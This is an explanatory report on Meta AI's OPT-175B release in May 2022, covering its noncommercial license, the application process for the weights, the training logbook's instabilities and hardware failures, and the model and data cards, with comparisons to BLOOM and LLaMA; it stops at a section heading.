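# Meta AI's OPT-175B Release (May 2022): License, Training Logbook, Model Card and Data Card

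## The release, its license and who got access

OPT-175B is a large language model that Meta AI, the research division of Facebook's parent company Meta, released on 3 May 2022. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It can write prose, translate or answer questions by predicting one token after another. The model stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, or parameters, and OPT-175B has 175 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, examine its internal workings and train it further, while a user who can only send in text and read the replies depends on the owner to do these things.

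In early 2022 nearly everyone who used GPT-3, the best-known model of this size, depended on OpenAI, which had built it in 2020 and sold access through a paid interface (an API). Only OpenAI and Microsoft could inspect the model. Tech Policy Press' *In the name of openness* described this arrangement as "application open but research closed". OpenAI said it restricted access partly to control misuse. The Next Web's *Don’t expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized* (2022) pointed to a simpler reason, that such models cost a great deal to train and give their owners an advantage worth protecting.

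OPT, short for Open Pre-trained Transformer, was Meta's answer. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, presented a family of models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, built to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance. The release had several parts, on different terms:

| Item | Who could get it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the smaller OPT models (125M to 30B in May, 66B later) | Anyone, by download | OPT-175B license |
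| Weights of OPT-175B | Applicants whom Meta approved | OPT-175B license |
| Metaseq, the code for training and running the models | Anyone | Mostly the permissive MIT license |
| Logbook of the training run | Anyone | Published with the code |
| Paper, with a model card, a data card and tests for bias and toxicity | Anyone | Published openly |

Three later models serve as comparisons. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, in July 2022. According to MultiLingual's *BigScience launches open-source LLM, BLOOM*, the AI company Hugging Face started the collaboration in 2021. Meta AI released Galactica, a model for scientific text, in November 2022. Meta followed in February 2023 with LLaMA, which Fortune (2023) described as newer and more advanced than OPT-175B.

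### One license, but an application only for the largest model

Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) stated that the OPT-175B license covered every model in the family. Only the 175B weights required an application, but anyone who downloaded a smaller model, such as the 125M one, took on the same obligations as a laboratory that had applied for the largest.

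Much of the early commentary confused being able to download the models with being free to use them for any purpose. When the 66B model appeared, Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available* announced an "unrestricted download". The download was unrestricted, but the license still limited what people could do with the files. That article is dated 23 June, while The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022) dates the same release to 23 May. The newsletter item *GPT-Free* said OPT could be "adapted for any purposes the AI community dreams up", which contradicts the license. Hugging Face, which hosts the smaller models, at first labelled them as MIT-licensed, which would permit almost any use, including commercial use. Its staff corrected the labels after a user asked about the mismatch on the 30B model in the forum thread *Facebook/opt-30b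 license*.

### What the license allowed and forbade

Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) lets the user copy, distribute and build on the software free of charge, anywhere in the world, but "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". The user may not transfer or sublicense this right, and Meta may revoke it. The grant covers only Meta's copyright, so it includes no patent rights. A little oddly, the definition of "software" lists programs, algorithms and code but does not mention weights, which were what most applicants wanted. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights at all.

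A list of prohibited purposes comes next. Users may not employ the models for:

- commercial or production purposes;
- military purposes or "in the service of nuclear technology", a phrase wide enough to take in a civilian power station;
- surveillance, including research and development relating to it;
- biometric processing, such as identifying people by their faces or voices;
- anything that infringes other people's rights or breaks the law, including access from a country under a US embargo.

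Most of this list adds little, because the grant already excludes everything except noncommercial research. The surveillance clause, however, also restricts academic work that would otherwise qualify. For example, a university team that measured how well OPT-175B sifts private messages would arguably breach the license, even if the team's aim was to warn about this capability.

The same prohibitions apply to "any data produced by the Software", meaning the text the model generates. An approved laboratory could not generate sample conversations with OPT-175B to train a commercial chatbot, or help a company do so. The clause would be much harder to enforce against someone who found the conversations on the web, because that person had never agreed to the license.

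The license sets surprisingly loose limits on passing the weights to others. It grants a right to distribute them and requires users to include the license and a copyright notice with any copy, but it also bans sublicensing, which suggests a limit on sharing. A researcher who gave the weights to a colleague at another university, for noncommercial research and with the license attached, could have argued that this was allowed. Meta's approval process did more to keep OPT-175B out of general circulation than any clear prohibition in the license.

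The remaining clauses protect Meta. It offers the software "as is", with no warranty. The license does not forbid uses in which a failure could cause serious injury, discrimination or loss of privacy, but users accept the risk and must put safeguards in place. The indemnity clause is a considerable commitment for a small research group, because the user must cover Meta's losses and legal fees if someone brings a claim over the user's work with the model or over the model's output. Meta keeps sole control of the defense or settlement.

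The license ends automatically if the user breaks any of its terms, and Meta can also end it at any time by giving notice, without needing a reason. After termination, the user loses the permissions, but the restrictions and the indemnity stay in force. The license does not require the user to delete the weights.

These restrictions put OPT-175B outside the usual meaning of "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which most developers look to for the definition, requires that a license not discriminate against any person, group or field of work. The bans on commercial use, military work and biometric work each violate that requirement. Most of the metaseq code, however, carries the MIT license, according to *Metaseq*, its entry in the Ecosyste.ms index of open-source projects. Meta AI was fairly careful about this distinction in its announcement, which offered "open source code" and, separately,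 pretrained models.

### Applying for the weights

Meta AI opened applications to academic researchers, people affiliated with organizations in government, civil society and academia, and industrial research laboratories. Susan Zhang, one of the model's lead engineers, wrote in Meta AI's progress report of 26 July, *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), that Meta gave high priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, used an email address at a university or industrial laboratory, and described their intended research in detail. Staff checked each request by hand for consistency and accuracy before sending a download link. A campaign group that wanted to audit the model for bias was eligible, but would probably wait longer than a university department if it lacked publications or such an address.

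By that date, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access, and Meta had granted it to 668 entities in 49 countries. About 300 of these were universities and 80 were industrial research laboratories. Meta did not break down the other 290 or so. The proposed projects included protein design, translation for languages with little digital text, content moderation and theorem proving.

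Dividing 668 by 4,500 gives about 15 percent, but this isn't an approval rate, because the first figure counts entities and the second counts requests. Ten people at one university could file separate requests and all be covered by a single approval, since the license lets one person accept on behalf of a whole employer. The figures also come from less than three months into what Meta described as a gradual rollout, so some of the remaining applicants were presumably still waiting. Meta published no count of refusals. Both the overlap in requests and the unfinished rollout suggest that the share of applicants who eventually got the model was higher than 15 percent, but there is no way to tell by how much.

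Researchers whose requests were approved still needed hardware that could run the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 350 gigabytes, far more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold. Meta AI advertised that its code could run the model on "only" 16 Nvidia V100s, a type of data-center processor. IEEE Spectrum quoted Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that he would love to use OPT-175B but that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure to run this model", and *GPT-Free* repeated the remark. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, put up a public interface that let people query OPT-175B without having the weights.

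Meta probably no longer gives out the OPT-175B weights in 2026, although the announcement page still has a request link. On 15 June 2023, an applicant who had waited more than a week without a reply opened a ticket in the project's code repository, and it was still open the following year in Facebook Research's *Issues* list. The repository was last changed in April 2024, and by January 2025 Meta had archived it, making it read-only. Meta does not seem to have announced an end to the program, which has most likely lapsed. The smaller models remain easy to get, and Hugging Face's *OPT* page still offered the 66B weights in August 2026.

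### Meta's reasons and the response

Meta had separate reasons for sharing the model and for holding part of it back. Zhang and colleagues argued that researchers could not properly study bias, toxicity or robustness in models they could not inspect, and that a shared copy would spare others the cost and carbon emissions of training their own. Joelle Pineau, then managing director at Meta AI, cited the gap between universities and industry. She told MIT Technology Review that releasing the model to researchers "was a no-brainer", in an article that Martin reposted as *Meta has built a massive new language AI*.

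Meta AI said in its announcement that the restrictions were meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Zhang and colleagues added that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment". They cited the model's tendency to produce toxic text, training data that deserved closer scrutiny, and evaluation methods that varied too much between laboratories. They had also left out known techniques for reducing toxicity, because their goal was to replicate GPT-3.

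The case for restricting commercial use is better supported than the case for requiring approval for access. The risk of misuse can justify an approval process for OPT-175B only if the model could do harm that the 66B model, which anyone could download, could not. The paper makes no such argument. Meta's own commercial interest is an obvious alternative explanation for the commercial restriction. Pineau acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that there was a lot of interest inside Meta in using OPT-175B commercially, and the license restricted only Meta's licensees, not Meta itself.

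Press reaction was mostly warm. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist and frequent critic of how companies build language models, applauded the transparency, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face called the release "a great move". The reservations were about the terms. In IEEE Spectrum's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI*, Connor Leahy, a founder of the open-source research group EleutherAI, welcomed the logbook as unprecedented but said that a model available only on request and under a noncommercial license "falls short of truly open". EleutherAI had released its own 20-billion-parameter model that February. Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, thought the training notes might be more useful to researchers than the model, and he favored commercial access to at least the smaller models. His comments appear in UC Irvine's excerpt from the article, also titled *Meta's Challenge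 to OpenAI*.

### BLOOM: restricting uses without choosing users

Two months after OPT-175B, BigScience released BLOOM, a model of the same size, with no application process. The Next Web reported that any person or institution could have it for free by agreeing to its Responsible AI License (RAIL), which allowed commercial use. BigScience (2022) then adapted that license into a general version for other models, the Open RAIL-M License of 18 August.

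The grant in Open RAIL-M is nearly the opposite of Meta's. It is perpetual and irrevocable, covers patents as well as copyright, permits sublicensing, and explicitly names weights and checkpoints (saved copies of a model). In exchange, users agree not to use the model in thirteen ways, including spreading verifiably false information to harm others, impersonating people without their consent, giving medical advice, publishing machine-written text without disclosing that a machine wrote it, and predicting whether somebody will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same prohibitions on the next user.

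The two lists of banned uses have limited overlap. Meta named sectors such as the military, surveillance and biometrics, while BigScience named harms to people and has no clause specifically on military use. The licenses differ more in enforcement. Meta could vet applicants before sending the weights and withdraw permission later, while BigScience had to rely on users keeping their word or take them to court afterward. RAIL also fails the Open Source Initiative's test because it restricts use, though by a smaller margin than Meta's license does.

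### From OPT-175B to LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, in the copy hosted by the software company Wind River, repeats the OPT-175B license almost word for word, including its mistakes. In both texts, Meta calls the EU's General Data Protection Regulation the "General Data Privacy Regulation" and describes "High-Risk Use" as "defined below" when the definition comes earlier.

Apart from the model's name, the only real change concerns exports. Meta replaced the phrase about embargoed countries, which had been in the clause on breaking the law, with a separate, much fuller clause. Users may not send the software to anyone on a government's restricted-parties list, use it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or for missiles, download it in a comprehensively sanctioned country, or disguise their location. Meta evidently drafted the clause in haste, because the list's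 opening words and its last item together read that users will not "not disguise" their location.

Meta again vetted applicants for LLaMA, and this time it required an application for every size of the model, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. About a week after the release, in early March 2023, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights by BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another. Meta sent copyright takedown notices but could not recall the copies already made.

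Nothing in the OPT-175B process would have prevented a leak like LLaMA's. By July 2022 hundreds of organizations had permission to download the full weights, and one careless or defiant person at any of them could have leaked them. No comparable leak of OPT-175B seems to have become widely known, and the most likely reason is lack of demand. Hobbyists could not run a 350-gigabyte model at home, and they could already download the smaller OPT models freely. The smallest LLaMA, by contrast, would run on a good gaming computer.

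Meta dropped the noncommercial condition when it released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, fourteen months after Zhang and colleagues called commercial deployment premature. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, quoted Zuckerberg as saying the model was available for "research and commercial use". The headline overstated the change a little, because the new license still prohibited some uses and required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask Meta for separate permission. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told NPR "We're not a charity" and said Meta expected outside developers to make improvements it could build into its own products. He did not present the change as a verdict on safety.

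## The training logbook

Meta published 114 pages of dated notes that its engineers kept while training OPT-175B. They recorded each run's settings, their reasons for stopping or changing it, and the machines that failed. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on the fast.ai forum, puts the team at nine people, while *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), a set of unofficial notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, puts it at five engineers. The five may have been the core team, and the nine everyone who took a shift watching the run.

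Zhang and colleagues wanted the log to show how much computing and human effort a model of this size takes, and how its developers improvise when something goes wrong. They thought papers usually leave this out because it is impractical for developers to test each mid-run change separately. Meta AI also cited publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, and from NIST, the US standards agency.

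### Ten false starts and two full-scale attempts

The team had 1,024 Nvidia A100 GPUs for three months. It calculated early on that the full training run would take about 33 days without interruption, which left roughly two months to choose a design and settings. Teague's notes give the training text as 300 million tokens, but this must be a slip for 300 billion, because the cluster could have processed 300 million in under an hour.

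The engineers spent the first month on about ten false starts. They began with settings from another project at their laboratory, then tried weaker weight decay (a constant pull that keeps weights small), the settings OpenAI had reported for GPT-3, and different limits on the size of each update. The team later found a bug in its code for tensor parallelism, which splits a single table of weights across several GPUs, and the bug meant that some of these trials had been wasted. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, course notes that quote the log at length, uses this episode to argue for testing code before an expensive run.

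Run 11 was the first attempt at full scale, using the team's best guesses. It soon became unstable, and the engineers restarted it several times. Around this time they also replaced one of the model's basic mathematical functions (GELU) with a simpler one (ReLU) and changed how the model represents word order. After watching the live measurements, they abandoned run 11 and began a new series, run 12, which eventually produced OPT-175B. Run 12 was not continuous either, and one log entry concerns a job labelled "12.52a". The 66B model also needed several restarts and, according to Teague, was even less stable than the 175B model.

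### How the training became unstable

Much of the trouble involved FP16, the 16-bit number format in which the team stored the model's weights. An FP16 number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, but its range is narrower. The largest value it can hold is 65,504, and positive values much below 0.00000006 round to zero. Training depends on gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would alter the model's prediction error, or loss. Many gradients are tiny, and if they round to zero, training stops adjusting the corresponding weights.

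The standard remedy is a loss scale. The software multiplies the loss by a large number before it computes the gradients, which makes every gradient larger by the same factor, then divides the gradients by that number before it updates the weights. For example, FP16 would round a gradient of 0.00000001 to zero, but with a loss scale of 1,024 the gradient becomes about 0.00001, which FP16 can hold. Zhang and colleagues used a dynamic version, in which the software lowers the scale whenever a gradient gets too large for the format and raises it again after a period in which none do.

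An occasional cut in the loss scale does no harm, but in the bad stretches of OPT-175B's training the scale fell toward zero. A scale below 1 shrinks the gradients, which makes the original problem worse. At about the same time, the activations of the model's final layer (the numbers it passes on to make its prediction) spiked and the loss diverged, meaning that it rose and did not come back down by itself. Zhang and colleagues reported that these three events were correlated, but did not establish which one caused the others. Teague's notes describe trouble with the loss scale as often coming first.

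The team mainly responded by going back to an earlier checkpoint and restarting with a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the weights smaller. It looked for a checkpoint where the loss scale was still at least 1.0 and after which the activations tended to shrink. Early in training, the engineers also lowered the gradient clipping threshold, which caps the overall length of the gradient, from 1.0 to 0.3. Clipping would then shrink a gradient of length 3 to a tenth of its size instead of a third.

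Other changes had mixed results:

- The team replaced its optimizer, AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not. Progress soon stalled, and the team switched back.
- Resetting the loss scale rescued the run from some divergences but not from others.
- A newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's library for training large models, eased the growth of the activations and also ran faster.

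Two of the team's original choices, FP16 and the learning rate, probably made training harder. The A100 also supports bfloat16, a 16-bit format with less precision than a 32-bit number but roughly the same range, so it normally doesn't need a loss scale. According to Teague, not using it was an oversight. The peak learning rate for OPT-175B was 0.00012, higher than for the 13B, 30B or 66B models, although developers usually lower the rate as models grow. Some of the later cuts may simply have corrected a rate that was too high to begin with.

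The log can't show whether a given change helped, because the team never ran two otherwise identical versions with and without it. A typical rescue combined an older checkpoint with a lower learning rate, so either or both might have contributed to a recovery. In the abstract for a later talk, which Fu (2023) circulated in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, Zhang wrote that such experimentation looks "rather haphazard" because there is too little computing time to test every choice.

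Researchers can make cleaner comparisons on small models. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) compares two 162-million-parameter runs that differed only in their random seed, one with loss spikes and one without. Rolling back the training and skipping the batch that seemed to trigger a spike only delayed the next one, which suggests that the problem lay in the state of the model and optimizer rather than in the data. Nobody has shown that this holds for a model a thousand times larger, but if it does, it would help explain why OPT-175B needed so many interventions.

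### Hardware failures and lost time

All the GPUs in a run like this work in step, so a single failure can halt the whole job. Zhang and colleagues reported at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures over two months, and the team replaced more than 100 hosts (servers that each hold several GPUs). For a manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran diagnostic tests, removed suspect machines from service and resumed from the last checkpoint. The researchers estimated 70 or more automatic restarts by subtracting the manual restarts from the number of replaced hosts, which assumes roughly one bad host per restart.

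The cost in time follows from three published figures. The training took 4.30 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and each of the 992 GPUs in use performed up to 147 trillion operations a second:

4.30 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.95 million seconds ≈ 34 days

Training on all 1,024 GPUs would take the 33 days in the team's early plan, but the actual run took much longer. Glenn Lockwood's notes, *OPT-175B*, date it from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 days, and also cite Zhang's figure of 56. The extra week may be run 11, which the team abandoned. On these numbers, the cluster did useful work 54 to 61 percent of the time. Lockwood estimates 52 to 59 percent.

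The cluster was probably running for more of the time than this, because 147 trillion is the top speed, not the average, and because work done between a checkpoint and a crash counts as lost. But the published operation count may overstate the useful work, since it seems to include calculations that the GPUs repeated to save memory. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives only 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or 25 days of work, which would put the lost time at 55 to 60 percent.

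The engineers noted in the log that idle nodes cost $2,500 an hour. If that price was for the whole cluster, as the size of the figure suggests, the 22 to 29 missing days were worth about $1.3 million to $1.7 million.

### Carbon emissions

Zhang and colleagues estimated that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, against outside estimates of 500 tons for GPT-3 and 380 for DeepMind's Gopher. Meta used the 75-ton figure to claim that it had built the model with one-seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint. In a footnote, they put the total at roughly twice that once they included trial runs, smaller comparison models and downtime. About 150 tons is therefore the better estimate of emissions from developing OPT-175B. The 75-ton figure is comparable to GPT-3's 500 tons only if the GPT-3 estimate also excludes such things.

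The source of the electricity matters about as much. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) recalculated OPT-175B's emissions from the log, assuming 34 days on 992 GPUs, and got 82 tons on the grid Meta had used but 137 tons at the US average carbon intensity. BLOOM used about a third more GPU-hours than OPT-175B but, by the same method, emitted only 27 tons because its grid was much cleaner. The 34-day assumption also leaves out downtime, which Zhang and colleagues had published the log to show.

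BLOOM's estimated carbon footprint also roughly doubled when more sources of emissions were counted. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimated 24.7 tons for the power the final training run used directly, and 50.5 tons after adding equipment manufacturing and the energy the computers used while idle.

### Public logs before and after OPT-175B

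BigScience's training logs were online before Meta released its logbook, and Zhang and colleagues linked to them in a footnote. Connor Leahy had nevertheless called Meta's logbook unprecedented, and Teague's notes describe it as apparently the first from a large language model's developers. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logs, starts with BigScience's experiments of 2021 and includes the logs of BLOOM and of GLM-130B, a bilingual model from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Meta seems to have been the first large technology company to publish a training log.

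BigScience had met similar problems in 2021 on a trial model of more than 100 billion parameters. Its engineers rolled back, skipped stretches of data and halved the learning rate, and after one huge spike the model took about 2,000 steps to recover. They found it most helpful to use smaller starting weights and add a step that kept the model's inputs in a steady range. Both changes had to be made before training began, so the OPT team could not use them once run 12 was under way.

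Meta published less about the training of its later models. For LLaMA it gave GPU-hours, energy use and emissions, but no log. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) included a detailed count of interruptions for the 405-billion-parameter model, but not the engineers' notes. It reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, about 78 percent of which Meta traced to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gave newer figures for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

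| Run | GPUs | Interruptions counted | GPU-days per interruption | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 105 restarts for hardware faults, two-thirds of them estimated | 530–600 | 54–61% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 unexpected, from all causes | 2,100 | Over 90% |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | About 3,500, at eight GPUs per server | 95–97% |

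Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates the same Llama 3 rate from the same data. By this measure, OPT-175B's hardware failed about four times as often per GPU, or around five times as often if only Llama 3's hardware faults count. The 35 manual restarts alone come to one per 1,600 to 1,800 GPU-days, a higher rate than Llama 3's from all causes, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the estimated restarts. The reason is less clear, since Llama 3 ran on newer GPUs in Meta's own cluster, while Lockwood inferred from terms in the log that OPT-175B ran on rented machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

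Automation made a bigger difference to the engineers, who had to do significant manual work for only three interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training. Meta also reported few loss spikes and no need to intervene to correct divergence. The Llama 3 team used bfloat16 and a lower peak learning rate than OPT-175B's, but it also changed so much else that this doesn't prove either one made training more stable.

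Researchers and teachers still use the OPT-175B log. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, links to it when describing hardware failures on a brand-new cluster. *COPUS* (2026) cites it for the practice of lowering the learning rate before a restart. In 2023, Mengzhou Xia and colleagues used saved checkpoints from OPT models of different sizes to compare how they learn, and found that models with the same prediction error tended to behave alike regardless of size.

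Other developers have continued to publish their mistakes, though more often in a report written afterward than in a daily log. Hugging Face's training playbook of October 2025 describes restarting a small model's training after a trillion tokens because of a bug, again in the tensor-parallel code. *K2-Horizon* (2026) records the spikes and rollbacks in training a 375-billion-parameter model. In the first phase of training, 69 percent of the spike episodes happened on stretches that the developers later discarded, so the history of the finished model leaves out most of them.

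*OPEN-1B* (2026) presents its training run as fully auditable and shows how far a small project can replace improvisation with fixed rules. The software skipped five updates whenever the gradient norm exceeded 5, which happened only twice during the run. Because the rule and both occurrences are public, an outsider can check what the developers did.

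## The model card and the data card

Meta documented OPT-175B and its training text in two appendices to the paper, a model card and a data card. Both follow formats that researchers proposed in 2018, when developers often released models and datasets with little explanation of their contents or purpose. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card, a short document on a model's purpose, performance and limits. The data card follows Timnit Gebru and colleagues' datasheet, a list of questions about where a dataset came from, what it contains and how people should use it.

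### A model card without test results

The OPT-175B model card has three parts:

- "Model details" gives the developer, release date, version number, type of network and license, with addresses for questions.
- "Intended use" names research on language models, particularly responsible-AI research, as the main purpose and researchers as the main users. Meta ruled out production use and real-world deployment.
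- "Data, limitations, and recommendations" explains that Meta chose the training data for "breadth and availability". It lists bias, safety, a lack of variety in the output and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) as weaknesses.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Meta's card covers the model details and intended use properly, but mostly refers to the paper for the data and caveats. It omits metrics and test results, as well as factors, meaning the groups of people or the conditions for which a model might perform differently. Mitchell and colleagues particularly emphasized reporting results separately for each group, and their example card for a smile detector gave error rates by age and gender.

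Meta had results of this kind in the body of the paper, which reports bias scores for nine categories, such as religion, age and disability. The card could have included them in one small table. A model card is supposed to serve people who won't read the paper.

The stated limitations are also vague. Meta wrote that the model is "not immune from the plethora of issues" that affect large language models, which would not help anyone decide whether it suited a particular job. The paper's section on limitations is much more useful. Zhang and colleagues reported there that OPT-175B handles direct instructions badly, tends to continue an instruction as if it were the first line of a conversation, and gets stuck repeating itself.

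Hugging Face's staff wrote a different card for the smaller OPT models that people downloaded from its site. According to a disclaimer on the 66B page, the official card is in appendix D of the paper. The staff copied Meta's paragraph on limitations and added a demonstration of bias, in which the model completed "The woman worked as a" with jobs such as maid and social worker, and "The man worked as a" with jobs such as bartender and bus driver. They printed only five completions of each prompt, which is too few to measure the bias. Their section on intended uses covers prompting, text generation and further training, but does not mention that Meta excluded production use.

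### The training text

Meta's data card lists five sources, which together hold 180 billion tokens, or 800 gigabytes:

- BookCorpus, a collection of books by amateur and independent authors;
- CC-Stories, a selection of story-like pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web;
- CCNewsV2, English news articles that Common Crawl collected between September 2016 and September 2021;
- eight parts of the Pile, EleutherAI's text collection: Pile-CC (web pages), OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to), USPTO (patents), Project Gutenberg (mostly older books), OpenSubtitles, Wikipedia, DM Mathematics and HackerNews;
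- an archive of Reddit discussions from Pushshift.io.

The card does not give each source's share of the text, so a reader can't tell whether Reddit makes up a tenth of it or half. This matters because Zhang and colleagues elsewhere called Reddit a primary source and partly blamed it for the model's bias and toxicity.

The card also leaves out how often text was repeated during training. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, so the model went through the 180-billion-token dataset about 1.7 times on average, though some sources may have been repeated more than others. Repetition matters for privacy because language models are more likely to memorize passages that appear several times in training.

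### Choices missing from the data card

Meta answered the data card's question about preprocessing by writing that the sources had gone through standard cleaning, such as removing phrases like "Chapter One". The preprocessing choices that probably had the largest effect appear only in the body of the paper.

Zhang and colleagues left out 14 of the Pile's 22 parts, either because they tended to cause gradient spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model or because the team considered them unsuitable. They did not report which reason applied to which part. The excluded parts include code from GitHub and programming questions from Stack Exchange. Leaving these out probably limited how well OPT-175B could write code.

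Reddit threads branch because several people can reply to the same comment. The researchers also kept only the longest chain of replies in each thread, which removed about two-thirds of the Reddit text. This presumably favored long exchanges over quick answers, so the model learned from an unrepresentative sample of Reddit.

The card mentions in passing that Meta removed duplicates, but not how. The researchers treated two documents as duplicates if their Jaccard similarity was at least 0.95. This is the number of text fragments the documents share, divided by the number that appear in either one. Two articles of 100 different fragments each would count as duplicates only if they shared at least 98:

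98 ÷ (100 + 100 − 98) ≈ 0.96

With 97 shared fragments, the result is about 0.94, and both articles stay. If two newspapers ran the same story with different opening paragraphs, both versions would therefore probably remain in the data.

### People in the data

The data card contradicts itself on whether the data relates to people. In the composition section, Meta answered that some documents do, such as news articles and Wikipedia entries. In the collection section, it answered "No" to the same question, then marked the questions about notice, consent and the right to withdraw consent as "N/A".

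The first answer is correct, because Reddit comments are people's own writing and news articles are mostly about people. The honest answer about consent would almost certainly have been that Meta did not ask for it, which was normal for text from the web.

Meta also left out six of the format's standard questions. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) includes them in its full datasheet for BookCorpus. Three are about whether the data is confidential, whether it is sensitive, and whether someone could identify individuals from it. The others are about ethical review, the availability of the cleaning software, and third-party restrictions on the data. The omission is odd because Meta kept many questions that it considered irrelevant and marked them "N/A". It may have worked from a shortened template.

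Several other answers are weak:

- On the impact on people in the dataset, Meta pointed to its bias and toxicity tests and referred readers to the model card, which contains none. Those tests measure what the model writes. They would not reveal a loss of privacy for someone whose old forum posts are in the data.
- On whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment, Meta replied that its pipeline "paves a way" to mining datasets on a larger scale. The paper's own remarks about stereotypes on Reddit would have answered the question.
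- On tasks for which nobody should use the dataset, Meta knew of none. Yet its reasons for ruling out production use of OPT-175B included toxic output and training data that needed more scrutiny, and these would apply to other models trained on the same text.
- On who collected the data, Meta wrote that machines had mined, filtered and sampled it. The paper credits three people with data curation and deduplication.

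### What an audit of BookCorpus had already found

Meta described BookCorpus as "more than 10K unpublished books". The dataset's creators had written that the books were by "yet unpublished authors", but Bandy and Vincent found that the authors had self-published them on the ebook site Smashwords. The collection had 11,038 files but only 7,185 different books. Meta removed duplicates, which would have eliminated most of the extra copies, so OPT-175B probably learned from closer to 7,000 books than 10,000.

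Many of the writers had also restricted copying of their books. Bandy and Vincent counted 220 appearances of two notices that forbid redistribution even for noncommercial purposes. They concluded that distributing the dataset had violated the copyright restrictions on many of the books, though they left the exact nature of the violations to copyright experts.

Meta twice described its component datasets as publicly available, but the original BookCorpus no longer was. Its creators had stopped distributing it, and Bandy and Vincent obtained the files only through a security flaw in the creators' website. Others had made similar collections from Smashwords, but these did not contain exactly the same books.

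Bandy and Vincent used the same format as Meta, so their answers are easy to compare:

| Datasheet question | Bandy and Vincent on BookCorpus | Meta on all of OPT's training text |
|---|---|---|
| Does it relate to people? | Yes, each book has an author | "Some documents" do; later, "No" |
| Did those people consent? | No | N/A |
| Could someone identify individuals? | Likely yes, for example from authors' email addresses | Question missing |
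| Does it contain errors or redundancies? | 3,853 surplus copies, 98 empty files and stray copyright notices | Only possible overlaps between sources |
| Does it contain offensive text? | Yes; about 1.3% of sentences include a word from a list of obscenities | It could |
| Does its makeup affect future uses? | Yes, because of the duplicates and an excess of romance novels | No risk named |

Meta could not reasonably be expected to audit every source this closely, but it could have cited the BookCorpus audit in one line, since the audit had been public for a year when Meta released OPT-175B.

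Meta still disclosed more than most developers of models this large. OpenAI had given the share of each of GPT-3's five sources, but identified two of them only as "Books1" and "Books2". A month before OPT-175B, Google had released PaLM and described its data mainly by type, such as social media or books. Outsiders could look up most of OPT's sources by name, and they could connect the BookCorpus audit to OPT-175B only because Meta had named BookCorpus. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the usual practice was to use as much data as possible with little selection, and called for "more scrutiny" of the training text.

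### BLOOM, Galactica and LLaMA

BigScience documented its data far more thoroughly than Meta did. It assembled BLOOM's training text, a collection called ROOTS, from 498 datasets in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. It described the process in a separate paper, and researchers later built a tool for searching the text. The BLOOM model card gives the share of each language and discusses factors such as language and demographic group, which Meta's card skipped. Mitchell, who by then worked at Hugging Face, helped write the BLOOM card.

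*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers on how much they disclose, supports this comparison. It gave BigScience's BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained further to follow instructions, 60 percent for data and 86 percent for labor, which covers the people who produce or label data. Meta's Llama 2 got 40 and 29 percent. On risks, however, Llama 2 got 57 percent and BLOOMZ got zero.

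Meta's next two releases improved on OPT's data card in some respects. For Galactica, Meta reported 106 billion tokens, 83 percent of them from scientific papers, and gave the amounts for other types of text such as code and encyclopedias. Galactica's model card lists researchers as the main users and warns against production use without safeguards, a milder restriction than OPT-175B's outright exclusion of production use.

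For LLaMA, Meta listed seven training data sources with a percentage for each, from 67 percent for Common Crawl to 2 percent for Stack Exchange. The LLaMA model card follows Mitchell and colleagues' outline much more closely than the OPT card does. It has sections on factors, metrics and ethical considerations, and includes test results with bias scores by category.

### Less about sources from Llama 2 on

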